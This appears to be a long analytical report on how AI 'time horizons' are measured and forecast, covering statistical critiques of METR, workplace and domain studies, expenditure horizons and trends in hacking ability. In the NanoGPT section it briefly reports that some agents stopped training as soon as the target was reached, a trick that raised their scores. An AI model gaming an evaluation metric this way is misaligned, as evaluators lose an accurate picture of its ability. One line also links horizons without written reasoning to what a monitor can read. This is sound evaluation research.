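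The labels also matter when someone sets a danger threshold in hours. The longest of the 228 tasks takes people about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks must follow the same straight line. If difficulty levels off between one week and one month, a small gain in ability will extend AI's time horizon across that whole range. If difficulty rises steeply, the time horizon will grow more slowly even though ability keeps growing at the same rate. This became a practical question when METR's update of November 2026 added much longer tasks.

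### Consistent attempts and scarce tasks

The baseline curve predicts that in about 60% of sets of repeated attempts at a task, an AI model will either pass every time or fail every time. The actual figure is 83%. Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty, and a model may also have a particular strength or weakness that decides its result on a task.

Repeated attempts at a task therefore add less information than the same number of independent attempts would. If the correlation between attempts is 0.5, six attempts at one task provide only as much information as 1.7 independent ones. METR's confidence intervals already account for this, because METR resamples whole task families and tasks as well as attempts. But more attempts at the same tasks will not narrow those intervals much.

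METR's original suite had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, the range that the best AI models were passing through in 2025. Critics said that 14 tasks were too few to support large conclusions about AI progress, and that METR had published the tasks' topics, which would make it easy for a developer to train for them, deliberately or not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed roughly 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours but none of its attempts at the six tasks of two to four hours. Its time horizon still came out just under one hour, partly because of its failures on those six tasks.

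A rough calculation supports the complaint. If an AI model always passes or always fails each task, an average pass rate of 50% on 14 tasks has a standard error of 13 percentage points, and repeated attempts don't reduce it. On a curve where each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, that error corresponds to 0.9 doublings, or nearly a factor of 2 in the time horizon.

Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original study, replied to this and other criticisms for METR in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026). METR had preferred a small number of good tasks, which was enough at first but was becoming a problem for AI models that could do tasks of two hours or more. Kwa defended the long-run trend on the grounds that it covers several orders of magnitude, so whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 or 3 seconds makes little difference to the slope. This is a good defense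 of the trend since 2019, but it gives much weaker support to any change in speed within 2025, because measuring that change depends on the few long tasks.

Barry's comparison of public and private tasks shows that a few tasks can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. About 15% of the suite is public. Removing those tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The large drop comes from Opus 4.6's sharp improvement on a few RE-Bench research problems, including one that Opus 4.5 failed on every attempt and Opus 4.6 passed on every attempt. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized them. Barry suspects that the result is genuine and that the suite is too small to measure it steadily.

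The choice of tasks can also change the estimated rate of progress. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the new doubling time fell within the old confidence interval. But METR noted that this interval covers the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites overlap heavily. The shift is therefore larger than the interval makes it seem.

### Errors in the human times

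METR's fit treats each task's human time as exact. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true time, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4.

Even random errors in the human times can lengthen the highest horizons, because the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates. To check this, Barry capped every task at 8 hours, which shortened recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. Barry also used SIMEX, a method that adds increasing amounts of random error to the human times, tracks how the horizon changes, and extends that trend backward to estimate the horizon with no error.

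| Method of fitting Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | After SIMEX correction |
|---|---|---|
| A slope for each AI model | 11 hours 59 minutes | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| One shared slope | about 8 hours 20 minutes | 7 hours 51 minutes |

The two methods' estimates initially differ by more than three and a half hours, but their final estimates differ by no more than 15 minutes. This suggests that the long original estimate came partly from the combination of noisy task times and a flexible slope. Barry warns against relying on the exact figures and can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%.

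SIMEX made no substantial difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so this error would affect estimates of recent growth. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, released six months apart, the horizon grew from 214 minutes to 719, doubling every 3.4 months. With the corrected figure for Opus 4.6, it doubled every 5.5 months. A comparison of two models is weak evidence, but it shows that noisy task times could account for a good part of an apparent acceleration.

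Over a longer period, errors in the human times matter less. METR found that adding independent random error to them barely changed its results. Kwa adds that task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. Even if METR had overestimated the lengths of the longest tasks by a factor of 2, with the error shrinking steadily to nothing for the shortest, only one of those doublings would come from the error, and the true doubling time would be about 8% longer.

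ErnestScribbler tested this more fully in November 2026 by including the uncertainty in human times when estimating the horizons and the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the confidence intervals around the horizons widened by 14%. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

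A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or five months of progress at METR's estimated pace since 2023. An error of this size changes the forecast for a threshold stated as a length of time, such as a month of human work. If the threshold is a particular task, the forecast stays the same because the task's recorded time is wrong by the same factor.

A possible bias in the task times could still mean that AI is progressing faster than the chart shows. If stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, they recorded shorter times than the people who did the easier tasks would have. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without knowing who attempted which task, and has asked METR for that data.

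### A constant chance of failure per minute

The logistic curve is convenient, but it doesn't come from any theory of how AI models fail. A simpler assumption is that an AI model runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task's human time. Its chance of success is then

p = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50% horizon. Success on a two-hour task is exactly as likely as success on two one-hour tasks in a row. The horizon for any success probability p is h × log₂(1/p), which gives 0.32h for 80% and h/69 for 99%. The table compares these figures with a logistic curve that loses 0.6 logits per doubling, typical of the AI models in METR's 2025 paper.

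| Success probability | Task length, constant failure rate | Task length, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | h/69 | h/202 |
| 80% | 0.32h | 0.20h |
| 50% | h | h |
| 10% | 3.3h | 13h |
| 1% | 6.6h | 202h |

An AI model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of 10 minutes under the constant failure rate and under 4 minutes on the logistic curve. The gap is wider at low success rates, which matter to an attacker who can retry. The model would pass 10% of 40-hour tasks under the constant rate, but 10% of 152-hour tasks on the logistic curve. Retries would help less than these averages suggest, though, because repeated attempts at the same task usually all succeed or all fail.

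Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, fitted both curves to 3,840 attempts at 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. They measured human time from each problem's publication and took the geometric mean of the five fastest solvers' times, because slower solvers may have started later.

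To test whether the failure rate is constant, they sorted the problems into six groups by how long they take humans and checked whether the logarithm of the success rate fell in a straight line from 100% success at time zero. The fit was good for many AI models, with a median R² of 0.92 across 22 configurations, but ranged from 0.47 for GPT-5.1 to 0.99 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's 50% horizon was 4.07 hours under the constant rate and 4.28 hours on the logistic curve. Its 80% horizon under the constant rate was 1.3 hours, similar to the 1 to 1.35 hours that the logistic curves gave for the three strongest AI models.

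This moderately supports a formula with only one adjustable number per AI model. A high R² on six points that were also used to fit the curve is a weaker test than predicting problems left out of the fit. With seven or eight groups instead of six, GPT-5.4's R² fell to between 0.85 and 0.89. The researchers also had to drop groups with no successes, because zero has no logarithm, and those groups could have shown the curve failing. They add that Project Euler suits the theory poorly, since solving a problem often depends on one insight instead of a long chain of steps.

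METR's data fit a constant failure rate less well. The 80% horizons in its 2025 paper were about a fifth of the 50% horizons, while a constant rate would make them nearly a third. Barry tested a more general curve, the Weibull, p = 2^(−(t/h)^k), which has a constant failure rate when k is 1. METR's ratio of one-fifth corresponds to a k of about 0.7, so the risk per minute falls as tasks get longer. The Weibull predicted left-out task families about as well as METR's own curve.

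The average risk can fall even if AI models don't become more careful on long tasks. If the risk is constant within each task but differs between tasks, the riskiest tasks contribute most of the failures at short lengths, and the average success rate falls more slowly at longer lengths. Similar averaging slows the fall in a benchmark's failure rate as an AI model retries.

### What an 80% horizon means

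Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, used item response theory to let METR's tasks differ in difficulty even when they take people equally long. Moss found that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long.

An "80% horizon" can then mean either the task length at which an AI model passes a task of average difficulty 80% of the time, or the length at which it passes a randomly chosen task 80% of the time. If half the tasks of some length are 2 logits harder than average and half are 2 logits easier, a model that would pass an average task 80% of the time passes 35% of the hard ones and 97% of the easy ones, or 66% overall. It reaches 80% overall only on shorter tasks, so its 80% horizon is shorter under the second definition. The two definitions agree at 50%, because the model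 would then pass 12% of the hard tasks and 88% of the easy ones, which average to 50%.

Moss estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 48 seconds for a random task. METR had reported 15 minutes. Moss first concluded that METR had ignored variation in difficulty and so overstated 80% horizons about tenfold. METR's side replied that its curve is fitted to all tasks of each length, so variation in difficulty already makes the curve flatter. Moss conceded that METR does not calculate a horizon for tasks of average difficulty, but doubted that METR's figure matches the random-task definition either.

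A statistician who works with METR did another Bayesian analysis using the random-task definition and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. The statistician suspected the difference came from tasks whose human times are only estimates. In Moss's statistical model, errors in those estimates count as real variation in difficulty, which lowers the 80% horizon.

The two reanalyses therefore differ by more than a factor of ten, with one above METR's estimate and the other below it. This is a serious problem for measuring how reliable AI models are now, but it affects forecasts less because it shifts all 80% horizons together. In Moss's projections, switching from a task of average difficulty to a random one delays 80% success on one-month tasks by 20 months if growth is exponential and by 11 months if it is accelerating.

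### Exponential growth or faster

Moss also compared four shapes for the growth of ability over time, using METR's data up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. A straight line in ability means the horizon grows exponentially. A quadratic curve accelerates, a power law can speed up or slow down, and a saturating curve levels off. All four fitted the data about equally well, but their projected dates for 50% success, with 95% intervals, were far apart.

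| Growth of ability | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The straight line and the quadratic give dates 10 months apart for one-month tasks and 31 months apart for 125-year tasks, so the choice of curve matters more for distant thresholds. The saturating curve almost never reaches either length. Moss warns that the intervals are too narrow because the calculation treats human times as exact. A fifth curve, which reaches infinity on a finite date, gave no useful answer because the estimated date stayed where Moss's starting assumptions had put it.

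A METR author replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and guessed that exponential or slightly faster growth would fit the whole period best. Moss refitted the curves with the older AI models included and still could not tell which fit best. The older results added a visible bend that no single smooth curve followed well. Under the straight line, Moss's doubling time was 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1 months), close to METR's own estimate. The doubling time is therefore one of the more reliable results, if the pace is steady.

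*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the length of the longest task on which an AI model is at least as reliable as METR's human participants. By this definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

The new measure is the task length at which the fitted success curves for AI and people cross, and this point is very unstable when the curves have similar slopes. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was 444 billion minutes, or over 800,000 years. It fell to 36 minutes under the assumption that better-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks. Comparing AI with people at the same task length is sensible, because people also fail more often on long tasks. But the data include so few human attempts on long tasks that the resulting growth rate is poor evidence of faster-than-exponential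 progress.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls forecasting in January that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. By March, an estimated horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had made that forecast look much too conservative, although Cotra did not take the estimate literally. By November, the longest horizon was about 40 hours.

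Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes in late 2025. A year of steady doubling from there would give about 19 hours at METR's estimated growth rate since 2019, 37 hours at the rate since 2023 and 92 hours at the rate since 2024. The November result is well above the first figure and close to the second. This is good evidence that the seven-month doubling time is out of date, but steady exponential growth at the rate since 2023 explains the result without further acceleration.

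## Human working time as a unit in other kinds of work

The 40-hour horizon of November 2026 comes from tasks in software, machine learning and security. Many dangerous activities, such as growing a pathogen, involve other kinds of work. For those, a danger threshold stated in hours makes sense only if tasks get harder for AI fairly steadily as they take people longer.

The time a task takes people does not always predict how hard it is for AI. Epoch AI describes a set of simple computer tasks that took people a median of 112 seconds, but the best AI systems at the time completed only a little over 40% of them. AI systems of that period could already find information quickly in texts that most people would need days to read.

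### From science questions to driving

The widest comparison is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which calculates horizons from published scores on nine existing benchmarks. For some of them, METR had only each AI model's overall score, which isn't enough to estimate both the horizon and the slope of the curve. So it assumed the average slope from its own tasks, 0.6 logits per doubling of human time, and calculated the horizon that would produce the score. This assumption matters most when scores are very high or very low. An AI model that passes 80% of a set of one-hour tasks has a horizon of about 5 hours if the slope is 0.6, but 2 hours 14 minutes if it is 1.2.

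| Kind of work | 50% horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's system) | Measured differently, by time between failures | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | Not estimated |

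A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind the other office skills. If a danger depended on operating ordinary programs, a forecast based on software tasks would predict it about two years too early, even though both skills were improving at the same pace.

METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but many of the human times were rough estimates. For one mathematics contest, it divided the three hours among the questions by assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. Benchmarks are also cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to train AI models for them. Common jobs such as management and nursing were mostly missing.

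On the video benchmarks, longer tasks were barely harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos over 1,000 minutes long. A long video may contain only a short relevant passage, so METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions with the relevant passages marked. Each doubling of the relevant passage's length lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, though the true effect could be zero.

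These results are weaker evidence about human working time than they seem. Someone who can skip through an hour-long video doesn't need an hour to answer a question about it, and METR found no readily available records of how long people took. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, a job's price was not significantly related to whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded.

METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if most AI models' curves fell by less than 0.25 logits per doubling of task length, because it considered the horizon meaningless in those cases.

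### Thousands of workplace tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, studied a much broader range of work. They started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of what people do in each occupation, and had GPT-4 pick out tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of the time. They collected 12,078 written examples of 6,648 of these tasks and gave each example to five of 41 AI models. Workers with relevant experience estimated how long each task takes and scored the answers from 1 to 9 as they thought a manager would. An answer counted as a success if it scored 7 or more, meaning that the manager could use it without edits.

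About 60% of answers succeeded, and task length made little difference. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the logit of success by 0.27, which would take a 60% success rate to 53%. The same analysis of METR's data gave a drop of 1.08, which would take 60% to 34%. Newer AI models were better by about the same amount on short and long tasks. Mertens and colleagues call this a "rising tide", in contrast to "crashing waves", where AI goes quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length.

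A slope of 0.27 per tenfold increase is 0.08 per doubling, a third of METR's minimum. On a curve this flat, a rise of about 2 percentage points in the success rate doubles the horizon. Measured in logits, progress on the survey's tasks was about 0.36 a year, much slower than the roughly 1.7 implied by METR's figures. Yet the survey's horizon doubled faster, every 2.7 months compared with METR's 4.3 months for the period since 2023. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates. They project success rates of 88 to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030 if the pace holds.

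Leaving out software doesn't explain the flat slope, because computer and mathematical occupations had a slope of 0.29. In half of the 22 job families, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero. METR's very short tasks don't explain the difference from METR's results either, because the slope in METR's data was still 0.99 without them. Mertens and colleagues calculate that errors in the workers' time estimates could explain the difference only if the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 5.5.

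They suggest that the tasks themselves differ, since METR's mostly have one correct result and workplace tasks often don't. The survey's format probably contributed too. Each prompt supplied all the necessary information and asked for at most 700 words. If a report takes a person a week because the facts are hard to gather, most of the work was done before the AI model started. Inconsistent ratings would also flatten the curve. If one verdict in five is wrong, true success rates of 90% and 50% appear as 74% and 50%, which removes more than half of the difference in logits.

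If the flat slope is real, AI would approach a danger threshold in this kind of work more gradually. Going from 10% to 90% success on a task would take 12 years at 0.36 logits a year, compared with 2.6 years at 1.7. Officials would have more time to notice the change, but attackers who can retry would also have years to exploit partial success.

### Inferring human time from AI results

Timing people is slow and expensive. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid it by estimating human times from AI models' results. They fitted a two-parameter IRT model to passes and failures on METR's 170 original tasks and four other benchmarks. On METR's tasks, the fitted difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. The researchers then used this relationship to predict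 human times for other tasks from their difficulties.

They checked the predictions on two benchmarks with some human data. On SWE-bench Verified, predicted times increased across the four broad time categories that human annotators had assigned, and matched those categories better than guesses that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 made from the task descriptions. On Cybench, a set of hacking-competition tasks, 92.3% of predictions were between half and twice the time of the first human solution. The R² was only 0.45, which suggests that the tasks covered a fairly narrow range of times. The researchers had also dropped every Cybench task that no AI model solved, so the method doesn't help with the tasks most likely to mark a danger threshold.

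Liu and colleagues used predicted times and found that the 50% horizon doubled about every six months. They present this as independent support for METR's trend, but it is only partly independent, because METR's human times set the conversion from difficulty to minutes and the argument for a straight line starts from METR's finding that horizons grow exponentially. The new evidence is that AI results from other benchmarks fit the same trend.

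Using AI performance to set the scale that measures AI performance is also circular. In the invented example, suppose AI model B passes a new task 10% of the time. The task's difficulty then equals that of the 256-minute task, so its predicted human time is 256 minutes, even if a person could do it in ten minutes. If AI is unusually bad at some kind of work, the method overestimates how long the work takes people instead of showing that AI is weak at it. A study that used only predicted times could not show that human time is a poor guide to difficulty, as it may be in the workplace survey.

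As with METR's own chart, the predicted horizon is essentially ability expressed in units of time. If the horizon doubled every six months, ability rose by 0.85 units every six months. Researchers still have to time people on a sample of the new tasks to find out whether the predicted minutes are right.

Estimated human times have other uses. In June 2026, for example, researchers used them to estimate horizons for AI models that answer without writing out their reasoning. This kind of horizon indicates how much a model can work out without leaving reasoning for a monitor to read.

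### Messy tasks and whole-work scoring

Witkin uses METR's own results to support the earlier criticism that its tasks are artificial. METR scored its tasks on 16 features that make real work messier than a test, leaving out tasks that take people less than a minute. On the messier half, no AI model in the 2025 study succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the main result. The low success rate is good evidence that the published horizons were too long for messy work, although the messier tasks may also have been longer, which would explain part of the difference.

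Witkin also objects that METR had only about three successful human timings per task, mostly from people in its employees' professional network. METR paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work, but also gave bonuses for finishing quickly, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

Passing a test is also easier than doing a job well. Lee notes that people in real workplaces may disagree about whether a finished task was done well. METR found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored by automatic tests.

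Reviewers' rejections can shorten the horizon considerably. Suppose reviewers reject the same share of passing work at every task length, and the success rate on automatic tests falls with task length at METR's typical slope. Rejecting one pass in five then shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of 1.8, and rejecting one in three shortens it by a factor of 3.6. If they reject half, success never reaches 50%, so there is no 50% horizon. A constant rejection rate below half leaves the doubling time unchanged, but if AI models learn to produce work that reviewers accept more often, the horizon after review will grow faster than the one from automatic tests.

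### Records from inside AI companies

In September 2026, OpenAI published success rates for tasks that its own researchers had given to agents. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded uncertain cases. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also announced in the report that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the intervention figure because the intern works under human direction, while a time horizon describes work that the AI does alone.

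Naam used these records, OpenAI's November update and a similar chart from Google to estimate 80% horizons in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He estimated about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from Epoch Capabilities Index scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

Much of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam cites an estimate that someone who knows the field can be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would still leave factors of 4.1 and 3.3 unexplained, or six to seven months of progress at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

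Naam's more important claim is that real horizons also grow more slowly. OpenAI's published figures support this at 80% success but much less at 50%. The table adds 80% horizons, taken from the same curves used earlier to calculate the 50% horizons from OpenAI's November update.

| Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
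| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The two rates differ because success rose more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The 80% figures are rough because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than the two-to-eight-hour tasks used to fit it. Still, the same records can support a claim of either rapid or slow progress, depending on the reliability required.

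According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement. But the company's September report says that researchers were handing over more high-level and longer work. If that also made the tasks within each time range harder, the figures understate progress.

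The kind of work may matter more than its length. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. OpenAI found an even wider gap between monitoring training runs and writing code to run finished AI models. On the October curve, that gap is equivalent to a nearly 40-fold change in task length, though the two kinds of task may also have differed in length.

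Google's records don't establish a trend, because its chart covers only one period. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety report from October, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it does find that AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved.

### Money as the unit

A measure based on human working time also omits the cost of running the AI. The philosopher Toby Ord warns that if this cost grows faster than time horizons, part of the apparent progress comes from higher spending, and AI becomes less competitive with people. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, counters that the best AI models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a human would cost, and that this percentage has not risen.

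In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a direct measure of cost called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent improves something by as much as a person would with the same money. Agents tend to do better than people below that budget and worse above it. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes.

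METR calculated that each further 1% of speed took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It based this on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each for computing and tried to reproduce their gains. The apparent improvements from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5% in speed, while a person with $10,000 would be expected to gain about 4%.

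A pass/fail test would have lost most of this information. With a pass mark of 2%, all six AI models would fail, and Opus 4.8 would look no better than Opus 4.1. A continuous score also provides more information per run, so testers need fewer runs to detect a difference between AI models, which matters when each run costs thousands of dollars. Fixing the budget makes results easier to interpret, because an AI model's success on a pass/fail task may depend on how much the tester spends.

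The score still depends on what counts as an improvement. Some agents stopped training as soon as the result reached the target, a trick that would not carry over to other AI models. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

The method suits few dangerous tasks, because it needs a problem with a numerical score, results that improve steadily with effort and a known cost for people to do the work. It also measures agents working alone, although people usually work with them. If agents eventually outperform people at every budget, the curves will no longer cross and there will be no horizon. METR tested none of the newest AI models of the time, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, so the results give little indication of how close that point is.

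The assumed cost of human work has a large effect on the results.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A uniform error in human times doesn't change the doubling time of METR's time horizons, but a uniform error in human costs can change the trend in expenditure horizons. A tenfold change in the assumed human cost multiplies Opus 4.8's horizon by 120 and GPT-5.5's by 59, and it changes which of the two is ahead. METR expects the ratios between AI models' horizons to hold if all agents' returns diminish in the same way, but the ratio between these two did not hold. Researchers would therefore need a much better estimate of human costs before they could use a trend in expenditure horizons to measure how fast AI is improving.

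## Tracking the approach to dangerous hacking ability

Hacking is easier to measure than most other dangerous abilities because a program can check whether an attack on a practice computer succeeded, and testers can time security professionals on the same tasks. AI companies have also acted on the results. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a model because of its hacking ability, and in September OpenAI announced that one of its models had crossed the "Critical" hacking threshold in its safety framework. Researchers had been estimating time horizons for hacking since mid-2025, so we can check how much warning those estimates gave.

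### Time horizons for hacking

In most of these tests, an AI model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. Many come from capture-the-flag contests, where the goal is to retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes applying METR's method to five hacking benchmarks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, published a larger study in 2026, which The Decoder summarizes in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses its own tasks and explains its estimates in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

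| Study | Tasks | Human times | Example of a horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | Five benchmarks, one attempt per task | Mostly estimates made with AI help | 6 minutes at 50% (best AI models) | About 5 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | 291 | Estimates, with help from ten security professionals | About 3 hours at 50%, with 2 million tokens (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex) | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |
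| AISI, February 2026 | AISI's own suite | Over a third measured, the rest estimated by experts | 16 minutes at 80%, with 2.5 million tokens (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

These horizons can't be joined into one series because the two studies used different tasks, and all the longer tasks in Peters's study came from capture-the-flag contests. Joining them would mean that the horizon grew from 6 minutes in June 2025 to about 3 hours in February 2026, doubling every 1.6 months, which is much faster than either study found.

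The token budget, which limits how much text an AI model can read and write during an attempt, also makes a large difference. With 10 million tokens instead of 2 million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at Lyptus's recent rate. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, found that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. AISI keeps its limit low so that results stay comparable over time. But newer models benefit most from extra tokens, so the low limit probably leads AISI to underestimate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

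AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single AI model was left out, which suggested a stable trend. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend. AISI could not determine how far above, because only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt.

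### Seven months ahead of trend

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and, through a program called Project Glasswing, gave access only to selected companies so that they could secure their software first. The program was meant to reduce the risks of wider access, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS. Anthropic described a "leap" in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Skeptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and had caused no catastrophe.

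Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a hacking version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

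A figure of this kind is a vertical gap on the chart converted into time:

months ahead = (score − trend on the release date) / (monthly rise of the trend).

If the trend rises 1.5 points a month and a new AI model scores 10.5 points above it, the trend would take seven months to reach that score. This calculation requires a scale on which progress has been steady and the new model's score is still measurable. Mythos Preview had nearly saturated the older benchmarks Cybench and CyberGym, so a pass rate on either would have hidden much of its lead. Epoch AI could measure the lead because the model had not saturated newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

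The figure also assumes an interval scale. If points above the trend line were worth half as much as points below it, the lead would be three and a half months. The figure also applies to just one version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that an early version was close to GPT-5.5, while the version released to companies in April was much stronger. Barry notes that METR used the early version to measure the model's general time horizon.

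Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploiting known flaws. The evidence on finding new ones was weaker, because every benchmark for that skill was saturated. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and a company that searches more may find more flaws with the same tool. On curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Only comparing old and new models on the same software with the same budget could show how much of the increase in recorded flaws came from better models rather than more spending.

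An AI model exactly on trend can still be the first to cross a danger threshold, because distance from the trend measures how surprising a model's ability is, not how dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* argues that Mythos did not break the overall trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed, but had crossed a line at which hacking ability became frightening. On that view, the restriction makes sense even if the seven months turn out to be an overestimate.

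Anthropic's lead over competitors was short. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reported that Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. But within a month, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. AISI later recorded 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a stronger version of Mythos Preview. Even that difference could be due to chance. If the nine successes were distributed at random among the 20 attempts, Mythos Preview would get at least six of them 18% of the time.

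### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone can download an open-weight AI model, and its developer can't then monitor its users or withdraw it. Defenders with access to the best closed models therefore have time to prepare only until open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model on its hacking index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

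In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks with five attempts each, the earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On simulated networks, it only matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Lyptus estimated the lag at 5.7 months. Epoch AI found a shorter lag in general capability, averaging four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index between January and May 2026.

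Measuring a delay this way requires much weaker assumptions about the scale than measuring a lead over the trend. The tester only has to find the date when closed models were equally good, and any scale that ranks models in the same order gives the same date.

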